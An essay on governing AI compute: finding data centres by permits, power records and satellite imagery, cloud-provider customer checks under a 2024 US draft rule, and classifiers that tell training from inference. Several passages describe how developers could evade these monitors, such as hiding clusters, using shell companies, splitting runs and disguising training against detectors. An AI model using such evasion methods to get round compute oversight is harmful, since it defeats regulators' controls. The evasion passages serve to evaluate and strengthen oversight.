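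A permit records what an owner said it would build, which may differ from what it builds. In 2024, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre in Memphis. By April 2025 there were 35 on the site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Residents learned of the extra turbines from photographs taken on a specially commissioned flight and complained, after which xAI began removing turbines.

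Electricity records are harder to falsify, because the utility measures the supply itself. An AI cluster draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Other users also have flat loads, including cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A flat load therefore gives officials a reason to visit a site, but they can't identify an AI cluster from it alone. A site with its own gas turbines may also take little from the grid, so its utility bill understates its size.

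### Pictures from above

Satellites give an authority evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation, even in another country. They can detect AI data centres because the chips produce so much heat in so little space that removing it usually takes large equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the power draw of a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips as more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in an ordinary data centre.

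Epoch AI looks for that equipment along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It usually has some clue to a site's location before it starts searching. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers searched free, low-resolution images of the county for newly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

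Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. It counts the cooling units and estimates each one's capacity from its type, dimensions, and number and size of fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Dividing the cooling capacity by a factor that allows for other sources of heat gives the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI then converts that power into a number of chips, using its estimates of which chips the owner was buying at the time.

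Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This was a generous test because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They think errors as large as a factor of two are possible in principle, and mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger ones. After they mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outside fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

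Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites when the project opened in November 2025. The project then covered about 15% of the world's AI chips, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten still used in 2026. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group working mostly from public sources has therefore located perhaps half of the total in a little over a year. Part of the rest is missing only because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly American ones, and generally leaves out any that opened before 2024. The smaller sites it misses could together hold a significant amount of compute.

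According to the Federation of American Scientists, high-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is trivial for one site. Photographing all of Malaysia once, about 330,000 square kilometres, would cost about $5 million at the lowest rate and about $100 million at $300 per square kilometre, and the images would soon be out of date because construction sites change within months. The Federation considers these images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and much better for following construction at a known address. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, for example, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre were complete. An image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August.

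Thermal images can also show when a finished building starts to run. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations often reveals this days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells the images, so the claim needs independent testing, but the physics is sound and Epoch AI uses thermal drone images for the same purpose.

### People who know

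Large sites also have many witnesses. According to Epoch AI, about 3,000 people from several organisations were working at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Chip installers, electricians and engineers can tell officials things that images cannot show, such as which chips are inside and who gives the orders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note strong precedent for them.

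Whistleblowing requires legal protection for those who speak and staff to sort good tips from bad. Even then, an authority can't control when tips arrive. A small site employs few people, and a government hiding a cluster from foreign inspectors can choose them carefully and punish anyone who talks. Whistleblowers are probably more useful against a company in an open country than against a state.

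### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Compare a site at the American limit of November 2026, about 760 H100s, with one a hundred times larger. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to include networking and other computing equipment, then by 1.4 for cooling and power losses at sites that don't belong to the largest cloud companies:

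760 chips × 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55 megawatts

76,000 chips × 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 155 megawatts

The larger site uses nearly a fifth as much power as San Diego. It needs its own substation and a lot of outdoor cooling, so it would be hard to miss. The smaller one could occupy part of an office building. With newer chips it would be smaller still, because 333 B200s reach the same limit and fit in five racks.

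Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the evidence changes as clusters grow from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They allow about one kilowatt per chip, which leaves out some of the overheads included in the calculation above. The last column assumes 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier tables.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Time to 10^25 operations |
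|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same kinds of equipment in far greater numbers | 3 days |

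Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their conclusion rests largely on one program, by Joshua Clymer (2025), that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix a lower limit, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one. If such a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million commercial buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

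There are also few enough genuine data centres above 10 megawatts that an authority could visit them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but at that size a cluster's electricity use looks like that of an ordinary business, of which there are millions.

All this assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Judging by their figures, an owner might be able to hide a 10-megawatt cluster inside a big factory, where a cooling tower wouldn't look odd. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Underwater sites would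 also be hard to detect through inspections or by satellite, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that researchers had not seriously investigated how easy it would be to detect.

The most confident estimate is for the largest clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and estimates that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. But the treaty would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. Satellites can't find clusters that small, so the treaty relies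 on tracking chips.

Outsiders can detect large clusters well enough to support a rule aimed at the largest training runs. At the table's rate, 10,000 H100s would take about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and a faster run would need a larger, more visible site. But 10,000 H100s is also roughly the smallest cluster outsiders can find, and it would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a month, so they might miss some runs above that threshold. The American limit of 760 chips is well below the size outsiders can detect, and BIS can enforce it only through the records of the companies that sell and rent the chips.

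### What a known building does not reveal

A complete register would list machines, but most of the proposed rules concern how people use them. Training and inference look much the same from outside, and Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data centre whichever it is used for. Once a building is finished, ordinary satellite images show little more than cars in the car park. Thermal images may show that the machines are running, but not what they are being used for.

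The size of a site limits how much computation it can perform in a given time. A site with 10,000 H100s, for example, would need at least about ten months to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. Officials who know the site's size and are worried about a run that large can therefore leave it alone for a while. However, the limit applies to a single site, and a developer may combine several.

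Often the register wouldn't identify the developer. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, even when it has measured everything else, because AI companies rent from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret. The owner of the building may not know what its tenants are computing, but a company that rents out chips knows who pays for them.

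## Making cloud providers check their customers

Customer checks are meant to establish who is really using a cloud provider's computers and for what purpose. Billing records don't show the purpose, and the person paying may be a front for someone else. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required all American cloud providers to check their foreign customers. The rule never took effect, but it remains the fullest legal text on the subject.

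### One order for 4,000 chips

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an American provider for 4,000 H100s for six months. At $1.80 per chip per hour, the order would cost about $31 million. Running 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the order.

Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, the provider first establishes a company's legal identity by collecting its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and board members. It then identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and records each one's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It checks all this against government registers and sanctions lists. Any company with a bank account has already had to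 supply much of this information, so this step should be fairly quick for an honest customer.

The customer also describes in general terms what it will use the chips for and names anyone it will sublet them to. This information is harder to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the details of the order, such as how the chips are networked and how many hours they are rented for, since training and inference tend to differ in both. Technical monitoring might provide further evidence.

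If a customer matches a risk profile set by the government, the provider reports that customer. The profile could include owners in a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

Once the chips are running, the provider adds up the chip-hours, as it must for billing. A customer that started with a small order and kept extending it would trigger warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With 4,000 H100s and a threshold of 10^25 operations, the warnings would come after about 37 and 59 days, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 73. If it hadn't passed the check by then, the provider would cut it off. These times would halve if the chips worked in 8 bits, but a record of chip-hours doesn't show which precision they used. The total can also overstate the compute used to train the finished model, because developers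 use two to four times as much once trial runs are included.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases. Chips are scarce enough that a customer wanting thousands has to negotiate with sales staff, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Providers keep records of what they supplied and whom they refused, and the government can order a provider to suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

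### The American draft of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) grew out of two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, the day before he left office, to target foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can identify them. President Biden's 2023 order added foreign customers who train large AI models. The resulting draft differs a good deal from the scheme for AI compute alone.

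| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Draft rule of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | Those near or above a compute threshold, American or foreign | All foreign customers, however small |
| Identity | Incorporation papers, directors, board, tax number | Name, address, source of payment, email, telephone, internet addresses used |
| Owners | Anyone with control or 25%, with identity numbers | Anyone with control or 25%, without national identity numbers |
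| Purpose | A general description | Nothing for ordinary accounts; details of large training runs |
| Government action | Can order a provider to stop serving a customer | Can restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks |

Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed. They would also have had to find out whether each customer was American, but American companies with only American beneficial owners would have been exempt from the other requirements. An American-owned laboratory renting from Microsoft, for example, would not have appeared in any report. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks on large customers of any nationality.

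For a large training run by a foreign customer, the provider had 15 days from the deal to report the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's parameters from theft. The department left the definition of a large model to a later notice. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the deadline was 30 days. Even then, a 90-day run that began on the day of the deal would have 60 days left when the report was due.

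But the draft offered no quick way to use those 60 days. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a foreign customer's accounts only on evidence of malicious cyber activity. The operative text also gave providers at least 180 days to comply, although the introduction mentioned 30.

The civil fine for breaking the rule could reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the order of 4,000 chips, that would be about $62 million. Anyone who broke the rule wilfully risked a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

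The department had asked for views in 2021 and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of services. Others predicted that skilled hackers would get round identity checks, or that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security later published the full draft and took comments until 29 April 2024.

One of the sharpest responses came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body made up mostly of small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centres and similar firms. It argued that the draft defined cloud services broadly enough to include a blogging platform. It also argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so the rule would in practice mean collecting identity papers from Americans too. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications,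 which had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

The objection about scope seems right, but a compute threshold would resolve most of it. The committee's finding is less relevant to AI training. A hacker may need only a few servers for a few days, and can open another account when the provider closes the first. Someone training a large model needs thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, under a contract that someone at the provider has negotiated.

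In AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the draft as proposed but not enacted. The revocation of President Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on training runs, but the general identity checks are based on the 2021 order. Since November 2026, some data centres have had to check their customers under the separate rule on remote access to chips.

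### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have had reporting duties since the early 1970s. According to Egan and Heim, regulators hardly enforced them until 1985, and few banks complied. That year the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from the whole industry rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, dividing their money among several accounts or days to avoid the reports required for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, until Congress made that a crime.

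One industry estimate is that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. These figures cover much more than identity checks. For example, they include the continuous screening of payments.

Banks' identity checks appear to achieve little for their cost. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate is old and leaves out crimes prevented when banks refused accounts. Still, it gives no reason to think identity checks alone would stop a determined, well-financed customer.

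Estimates of the cost of one check differ widely. The Commerce Department assumed 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review. The survey came from a company that sells software for such reviews and so had a reason to stress their cost. But 20 minutes is hardly enough to trace the owners of a foreign company when they hold their shares through two other companies.

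The total cost depends more on the number of customers checked than on the price of each check. A provider with a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million at the department's figure and at least $500 million at the banks' figure. A rule that covered only customers who rent at least 760 H100s, the American limit of November 2026, would require far fewer checks. The chips that the five leading developers don't use could serve at most about 18,000 such customers at once, and the true number must be far smaller, since the owners use many of those chips themselves. Even 18,000 checks at $4,500 each would cost $81 million, less than renting the chips for a single run of 10^26 operations.

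With so few customers, a provider can visit each one's office, interview its research staff and read its audited accounts, which a bank can't do for every customer. Delays from these checks would be a bigger problem than their cost. A check that took 210 days would last longer than many training runs, and the chips would go to another customer in the meantime.

A bank has the easier job in other ways. It can see the amount, sender and recipient of every payment, while a cloud provider may know only that certain chips were busy. A suspicious payment often passes through several banks, any of which might notice it, but a rental may involve only one provider. And a court can sometimes recover laundered money years later, whereas ending a customer's service does nothing about a model the customer has already copied.

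### Shell companies and chains of resellers

A shell company exists on paper but does little or no business of its own. Suppose one investor controls the Singapore company through five friends who each hold 20% of the shares, so none of them meets the 25% test. The investor still counts as an owner because he has substantial control, but the provider will learn of him only if somebody reveals their private agreement.

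Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make such arrangements harder. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so a provider can't rely on the register to show who owns an American shell company.

The size of the order helps, however, because a company with no staff, research record or revenue will struggle to explain where it got $31 million. Egan and Heim add that there are few large customers, so the government could investigate them itself and make spot checks. A genuine company that lends its account to somebody else is harder to catch. Under the draft rule, providers would have recorded the internet address and time of each login, which might show people working from an unexpected country, but a cheap virtual private network hides their location.

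Resellers make identification harder because they buy capacity from a provider and sell it on, so the provider's records list the reseller as the customer. The draft gave American resellers the same duties as providers, though they could adopt their supplier's checking programme instead of writing their own. Foreign resellers were outside American jurisdiction, so the Department of Commerce planned to reach them through their suppliers. An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran equivalent checks. The provider had to produce the reseller's written programme within 10 days of an official request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to correct a problem.

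This works for a chain with one reseller. If that reseller sells to a second one, the first can check the second properly and still not know who is using the chips. The draft defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider, and it didn't make clear who had to check buyers further down the chain. The department couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat their reseller lists as business secrets.

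A stricter rule could bar a chip owner from linking more than a set number of chips for one user until it has that user's name. The owner is well placed to enforce this because it can see that someone has reserved 4,000 linked chips for six months, even when three companies stand between it and the user. Resellers would object that the owner could use the names to sell to their customers directly. They could instead send the names to the government under seal, but the owner would then depend on officials to compare names and respond before the customer's start date.

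### Small providers and customers who leave

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a few rich companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle. The Commerce Department's wider draft would have applied to at least 25 providers and perhaps as many as 1,837 firms including resellers. The department took the higher figure from a census of telecommunications resellers, 99% of which have fewer than 500 employees, and did not know how many of them sell cloud services. Its estimate of the total cost therefore ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year.

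The department refused to exempt small firms, on the grounds that attackers would use them. The same reasoning holds for AI compute. A specialist provider with a single hall of 760 H100s can supply a customer at the American limit, and at $1.80 per chip per hour it earns about $12 million a year if all the chips are busy. It can pay $4,500 for a check, but it may have nobody who can read a foreign company register or recognise a forged certificate. It could hire a firm that already does these checks for banks, but it would still have no more reason to refuse a customer who wants to rent the entire hall.

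Customers may also move abroad to avoid the checks. The draft didn't count an American provider's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so a subsidiary selling from its own data centre abroad apparently wouldn't have had to check its customers. Egan and Heim warn that customers who value privacy would move to countries with looser rules, and that American companies would lose business and the government would lose information as a result.

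Their remedy is an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards, and banks elsewhere check customers from those countries more carefully. For compute, the United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse to join.

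In the short term, customers who want to avoid checks have few other places to go, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and chips are scarce everywhere. But an international standard would take much longer to establish than a data centre takes to build, and countries that attract customers by not checking them would lose that business if they adopted the standard.

### Keeping the answers confidential

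A rival who knew the number of chips in a developer's order, the dates and the expected operations could estimate when the developer's next model would appear and roughly how large it would be. The draft therefore required providers to limit access to employees who needed the records and to protect the records from outsiders.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to catch customers who split one project between two providers, each of which sees only a medium-sized order. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers, but American competition law may forbid competitors to do this. They note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress could also write an exemption into law.

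Private set intersection would reduce how much providers reveal. Two providers run a joint calculation on their encrypted customer lists and learn only which entries appear on both. This would find a company that rents from both under its own name, but not one that uses two names and two sets of apparent owners. A customer who splits a training run on purpose has a strong reason to use separate identities.

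### Developers that own their clusters

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which rely mainly on their parent companies' chips, account for just over half of the compute that the five leading developers use. A rule that applies only to rentals would miss most of that. It would also favour companies rich enough to build their own clusters over those that have to rent.

When a developer such as Google uses its own computing power, the authority already knows who owns the company without a customer check. But there is no second company that knows how much compute the developer is using, keeps a record of it and can switch it off.

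Egan and Heim suggest that large companies keep the same records on their own computing use as they would on an outside customer's. They think this would probably need a new executive order, because the 2021 order concerns cloud services sold to others. The records would be only as reliable as the company that wrote them. Officers in a separate compliance office could sign the records and be personally liable for false statements, but they would work for the company whose training run they might have to stop. Outside auditors could also compare the records with the chips' operating logs.

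Governments could also put duties on the companies that sell chips. A seller can identify the buyer of 100,000 chips at the time of sale, which helps to complete the register of clusters. But the seller does not see how the buyer uses them afterwards.

### Providers with a stake in the customer

Renting computing power doesn't guarantee an independent check either. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. When a customer's training goes well, these providers profit from both the rent and their shares in the customer. They would lose money on both if they filed a report that delayed the run.

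The drafters at the Commerce Department considered such deals. In one of their examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor must report the arrangement if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. "Reason to believe" includes cases where the provider deliberately avoids finding out. But the example concerns only foreign developers, and the largest investments of this kind are between American companies.

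Google and Amazon also develop models that compete with Anthropic's, and SpaceX, through SpaceXAI, competes with its own tenants, Anthropic and Google. A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite temptation: it could use the check to learn about the rival's plans, or delay the rival's order with more questions while its own developers keep working.

An authority can reduce both problems by making the decision itself. The provider would collect the documents and send them to officials, who would apply a published test within a fixed time. This would protect the provider's rivals from invented objections, but officials would still depend on the provider for the facts. Egan and Heim expect providers to understand the technology much better than any new regulator, and advise the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry doesn't control its own supervision.

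Proposals also include rewards for employees who report violations, and penalties large enough to deter them. The draft rule would let the department request audits, and the department asked the public whether audits should be compulsory. An auditor that the provider chooses and pays has an incentive to overlook problems, which the authority could reduce by choosing the auditor itself. Barring the provider's compliance staff from sharing customer information with its model developers would help protect identity documents. It would do less to protect the size and timing of a training run, because the staff who install and bill for the chips have to know them anyway.

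### Signs that the checks are failing

An authority can't count undetected false customers, so it has to look for indirect signs. The draft would have made each provider report every year how often it had failed to verify a customer. A provider with thousands of foreign accounts and no failures is probably accepting whatever documents it receives. Very many reports can also be a bad sign, if providers afraid of fines are reporting everyone and leaving officials to find the few cases that matter.

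Inconsistent records are more telling. A provider may list 10,000 chips on the register of clusters but name users for only 6,000. Several new companies may pay from the same account, or the final customer named in a file may turn out to be another reseller. The clearest evidence would be a published model that must have taken more than 10^25 operations to train but matches no provider's records and no declared cluster, although a developer with something to hide may never publish its model.

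The authority could test providers without waiting for such a discovery. Its staff could pose as a newly formed company with nominee shareholders, order several thousand chips from multiple providers, and count how many providers ask who is paying.

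## Telling what a customer is running

Suppose the Singapore company passes the identity check and gets its 4,000 H100s. It has told the provider that it will use them to run a finished model for paying users. The provider can normally read the company's code or data only with the company's permission or under a legal order, so it has to check this claim by other means.

### What the provider already records

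Cloud companies collect a good deal of relevant information for other reasons. Heim and colleagues identified it from the privacy policies of large and small providers and from interviews with six providers. The billing records are the most reliable part, and they list how many chips of each type a customer rents, in what configuration, and for how many hours. A customer can hardly falsify them, because it can't compute on chips it hasn't rented.

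Providers also measure the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster, partly to charge for it, and they watch power use and the traffic between servers to spot faults. Some also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. A customer can change these readings by making its program run differently, which usually slows the program down. Providers don't collect the program itself, the training data or the training settings.

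A large training run leaves traces in most of these records. It uses many chips connected by fast links, keeps them about equally busy for weeks, and sends results between them in regular patterns. It also needs little contact with the internet, whereas a model serving users receives questions and sends back answers all day.

Training and inference also use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months, while the load from inference varies at random. The chips in a training run also reach their peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that training left about 3% of power capacity spare and inference about 21%.

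### From chip-hours to operations

Before asking what the chips are doing, a provider can work out how much they could have done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version needs only the bill and the formula from the first section. For the Singapore order, with 16-bit operations and 40% of the peak:

4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.7 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

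The provider knows the number of chips and the time almost exactly, so nearly all the error comes from the other terms. The table shows the result for fractions of the peak from 30% to 50%, and if trial runs take up part of the total.

| Assumption | Operations in six months |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, all for one model | 1.9 to 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit operations, all for one model | 3.8 to 6.3 × 10^25 |
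| 16-bit operations, three quarters of them in trial runs | 0.5 to 0.8 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between them. Even specialists can get such calculations wrong. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26.

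Measurements from the machines can help narrow down what a customer is running. Chips have built-in counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have carried out. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. In one test cited by *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below its rated maximum, and its power use changed significantly with the number of examples the chips processed at a time.

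Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit for any single model, since the customer may have divided the operations among several jobs. The method is therefore more useful for clearing small customers than for catching large ones. Three hundred H100s can't reach 10^25 operations in six months even at their full 8-bit speed, so a provider can ignore a customer of that size unless the customer might also be renting elsewhere. But the provider needs to know what kind of work the Singapore company is running on the chips.

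### Sorting training from inference

Heim and colleagues propose that each provider first list the configurations it sells that are big enough to train a leading model, which may be only a few. The provider would run or simulate known jobs on each one, record the power use, traffic and chip activity, and use the recordings to set limits or to build a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into categories. Customers who rent one of these configurations would declare how they intend to use it. The provider would check the declaration using the classifier, and staff would follow up if the result was uncertain or didn't match the declaration. If the Singapore company's chips ran at a constant rate for five weeks with almost no traffic to the internet, staff would call to ask why.

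In 2024 there was little evidence on how well cloud providers could tell what a customer was running. Researchers had used records of jobs at an MIT computing centre to build classifiers that told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also pointed out that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

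The largest of the recent tests is by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 programs 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. The programs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they took nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory in use. Their classifier used these readings to distinguish training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it scored above 99% every time, so it may also work on new hardware.

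A 3% false-alarm rate would produce frequent errors because the classifier judges 30 seconds at a time. If its errors fell at random, about 88 times a day it would mistake a machine running only inference for one that was training. Averaging several hours of readings would remove random errors, but not those caused by a program that always resembles training. Suppose that 3% of customers who were not training were still flagged after averaging, and that a provider had 1,000 large customers, of whom 50 were training. The classifier would flag 49 of the 50, along with 29 others. Staff could probably make 29 phone calls, but a rule that cut customers off automatically would seriously harm those 29.

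Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier in response. The classifier still detected most of the training when they tested it on new kinds of disguise. Its worst results, from 43% to 87%, came when the person hiding the training could study a copy of the previous classifier. Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging for a rule about large training runs, though their biggest machine had eight chips.

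All this assumes that the readings are genuine, but they come from software, and whoever controls the machine can falsify them. On an ordinary rental, the provider controls the lowest layer of software. But some customers rent "bare metal" servers and run all the software themselves, and a developer with its own data centre controls everything. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them on the way to the inspector, and stop anyone from replacing the classifier.

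An inspector could instead measure the electricity a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, at 10 million readings a second, from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. It relied largely on detecting when the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens during inference. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier still caught nearly all of the training under three of them, but missed more under the fourth until they added another rule. However, the probe has to be inside the server, and an authority could hardly install and guard one on each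 of a cluster's thousands of chips.

A meter on the building's supply cable would be far more practical. A training run's power draw looks steady from hour to hour, but it dips about once a second as the chips stop calculating and exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a technique from sonar to track this rhythm as its speed changes. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

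The most effective of the eight forms of concealment tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an authority watching 1,000 innocent sites would investigate about one by mistake each day. In small experiments, a developer using concealment also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same held at full size, a run of 10^26 operations that would otherwise cost $125 million in chip rental would cost between $240 million and $460 million.

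These results come from simulated data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference load themselves because the model of power use they started from didn't include one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Data centres already have reasons to smooth out swings in their power use, which cause trouble for the grid, and enough smoothing would erase the signal. None of the three experiments used measurements from a cluster of thousands of chips. A provider or a large developer could run that test in a few weeks with its own records. Until one does, the accuracy figures justify a pilot scheme but not fines.

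### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, and much of it is inference. The model may generate thousands of words of reasoning on each of many problems before the developer's software adjusts its parameters. Meanwhile, the chips do the same work they would do for a paying user.

By a rough calculation, when a model is trained on text it generates, generating that text can take more than half the time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But models generate one token at a time, which uses less of the chips' capacity. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed during generation and 40% during training, generation takes 57% of the time. The share rises if the developer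 discards most of the attempts without training on them.

A developer can also split a training project between separate groups of chips, so that one group runs only inference for months. Classifying each chip alone would correctly label that group's work as inference but would not show that it is part of training. The group's traffic might reveal its role, since it sends its answers to the other group instead of to users.

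None of the three 2026 experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become too alike to tell apart, partly because adapting a finished model is becoming more powerful. It adds that nobody has yet worked out a comprehensive way to govern inference compute. A rule that depends on telling training from inference is therefore likely to work less well each year, which strengthens the case for limiting clusters instead of training runs.

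### Runs divided among several providers

A limit on total operations gives a developer a reason to divide a run so that each part stays below the limit. The parts might run one after another or at the same time, possibly with different providers. A single provider can easily add up what one customer does in its own data centres, so the difficult cases involve several providers.

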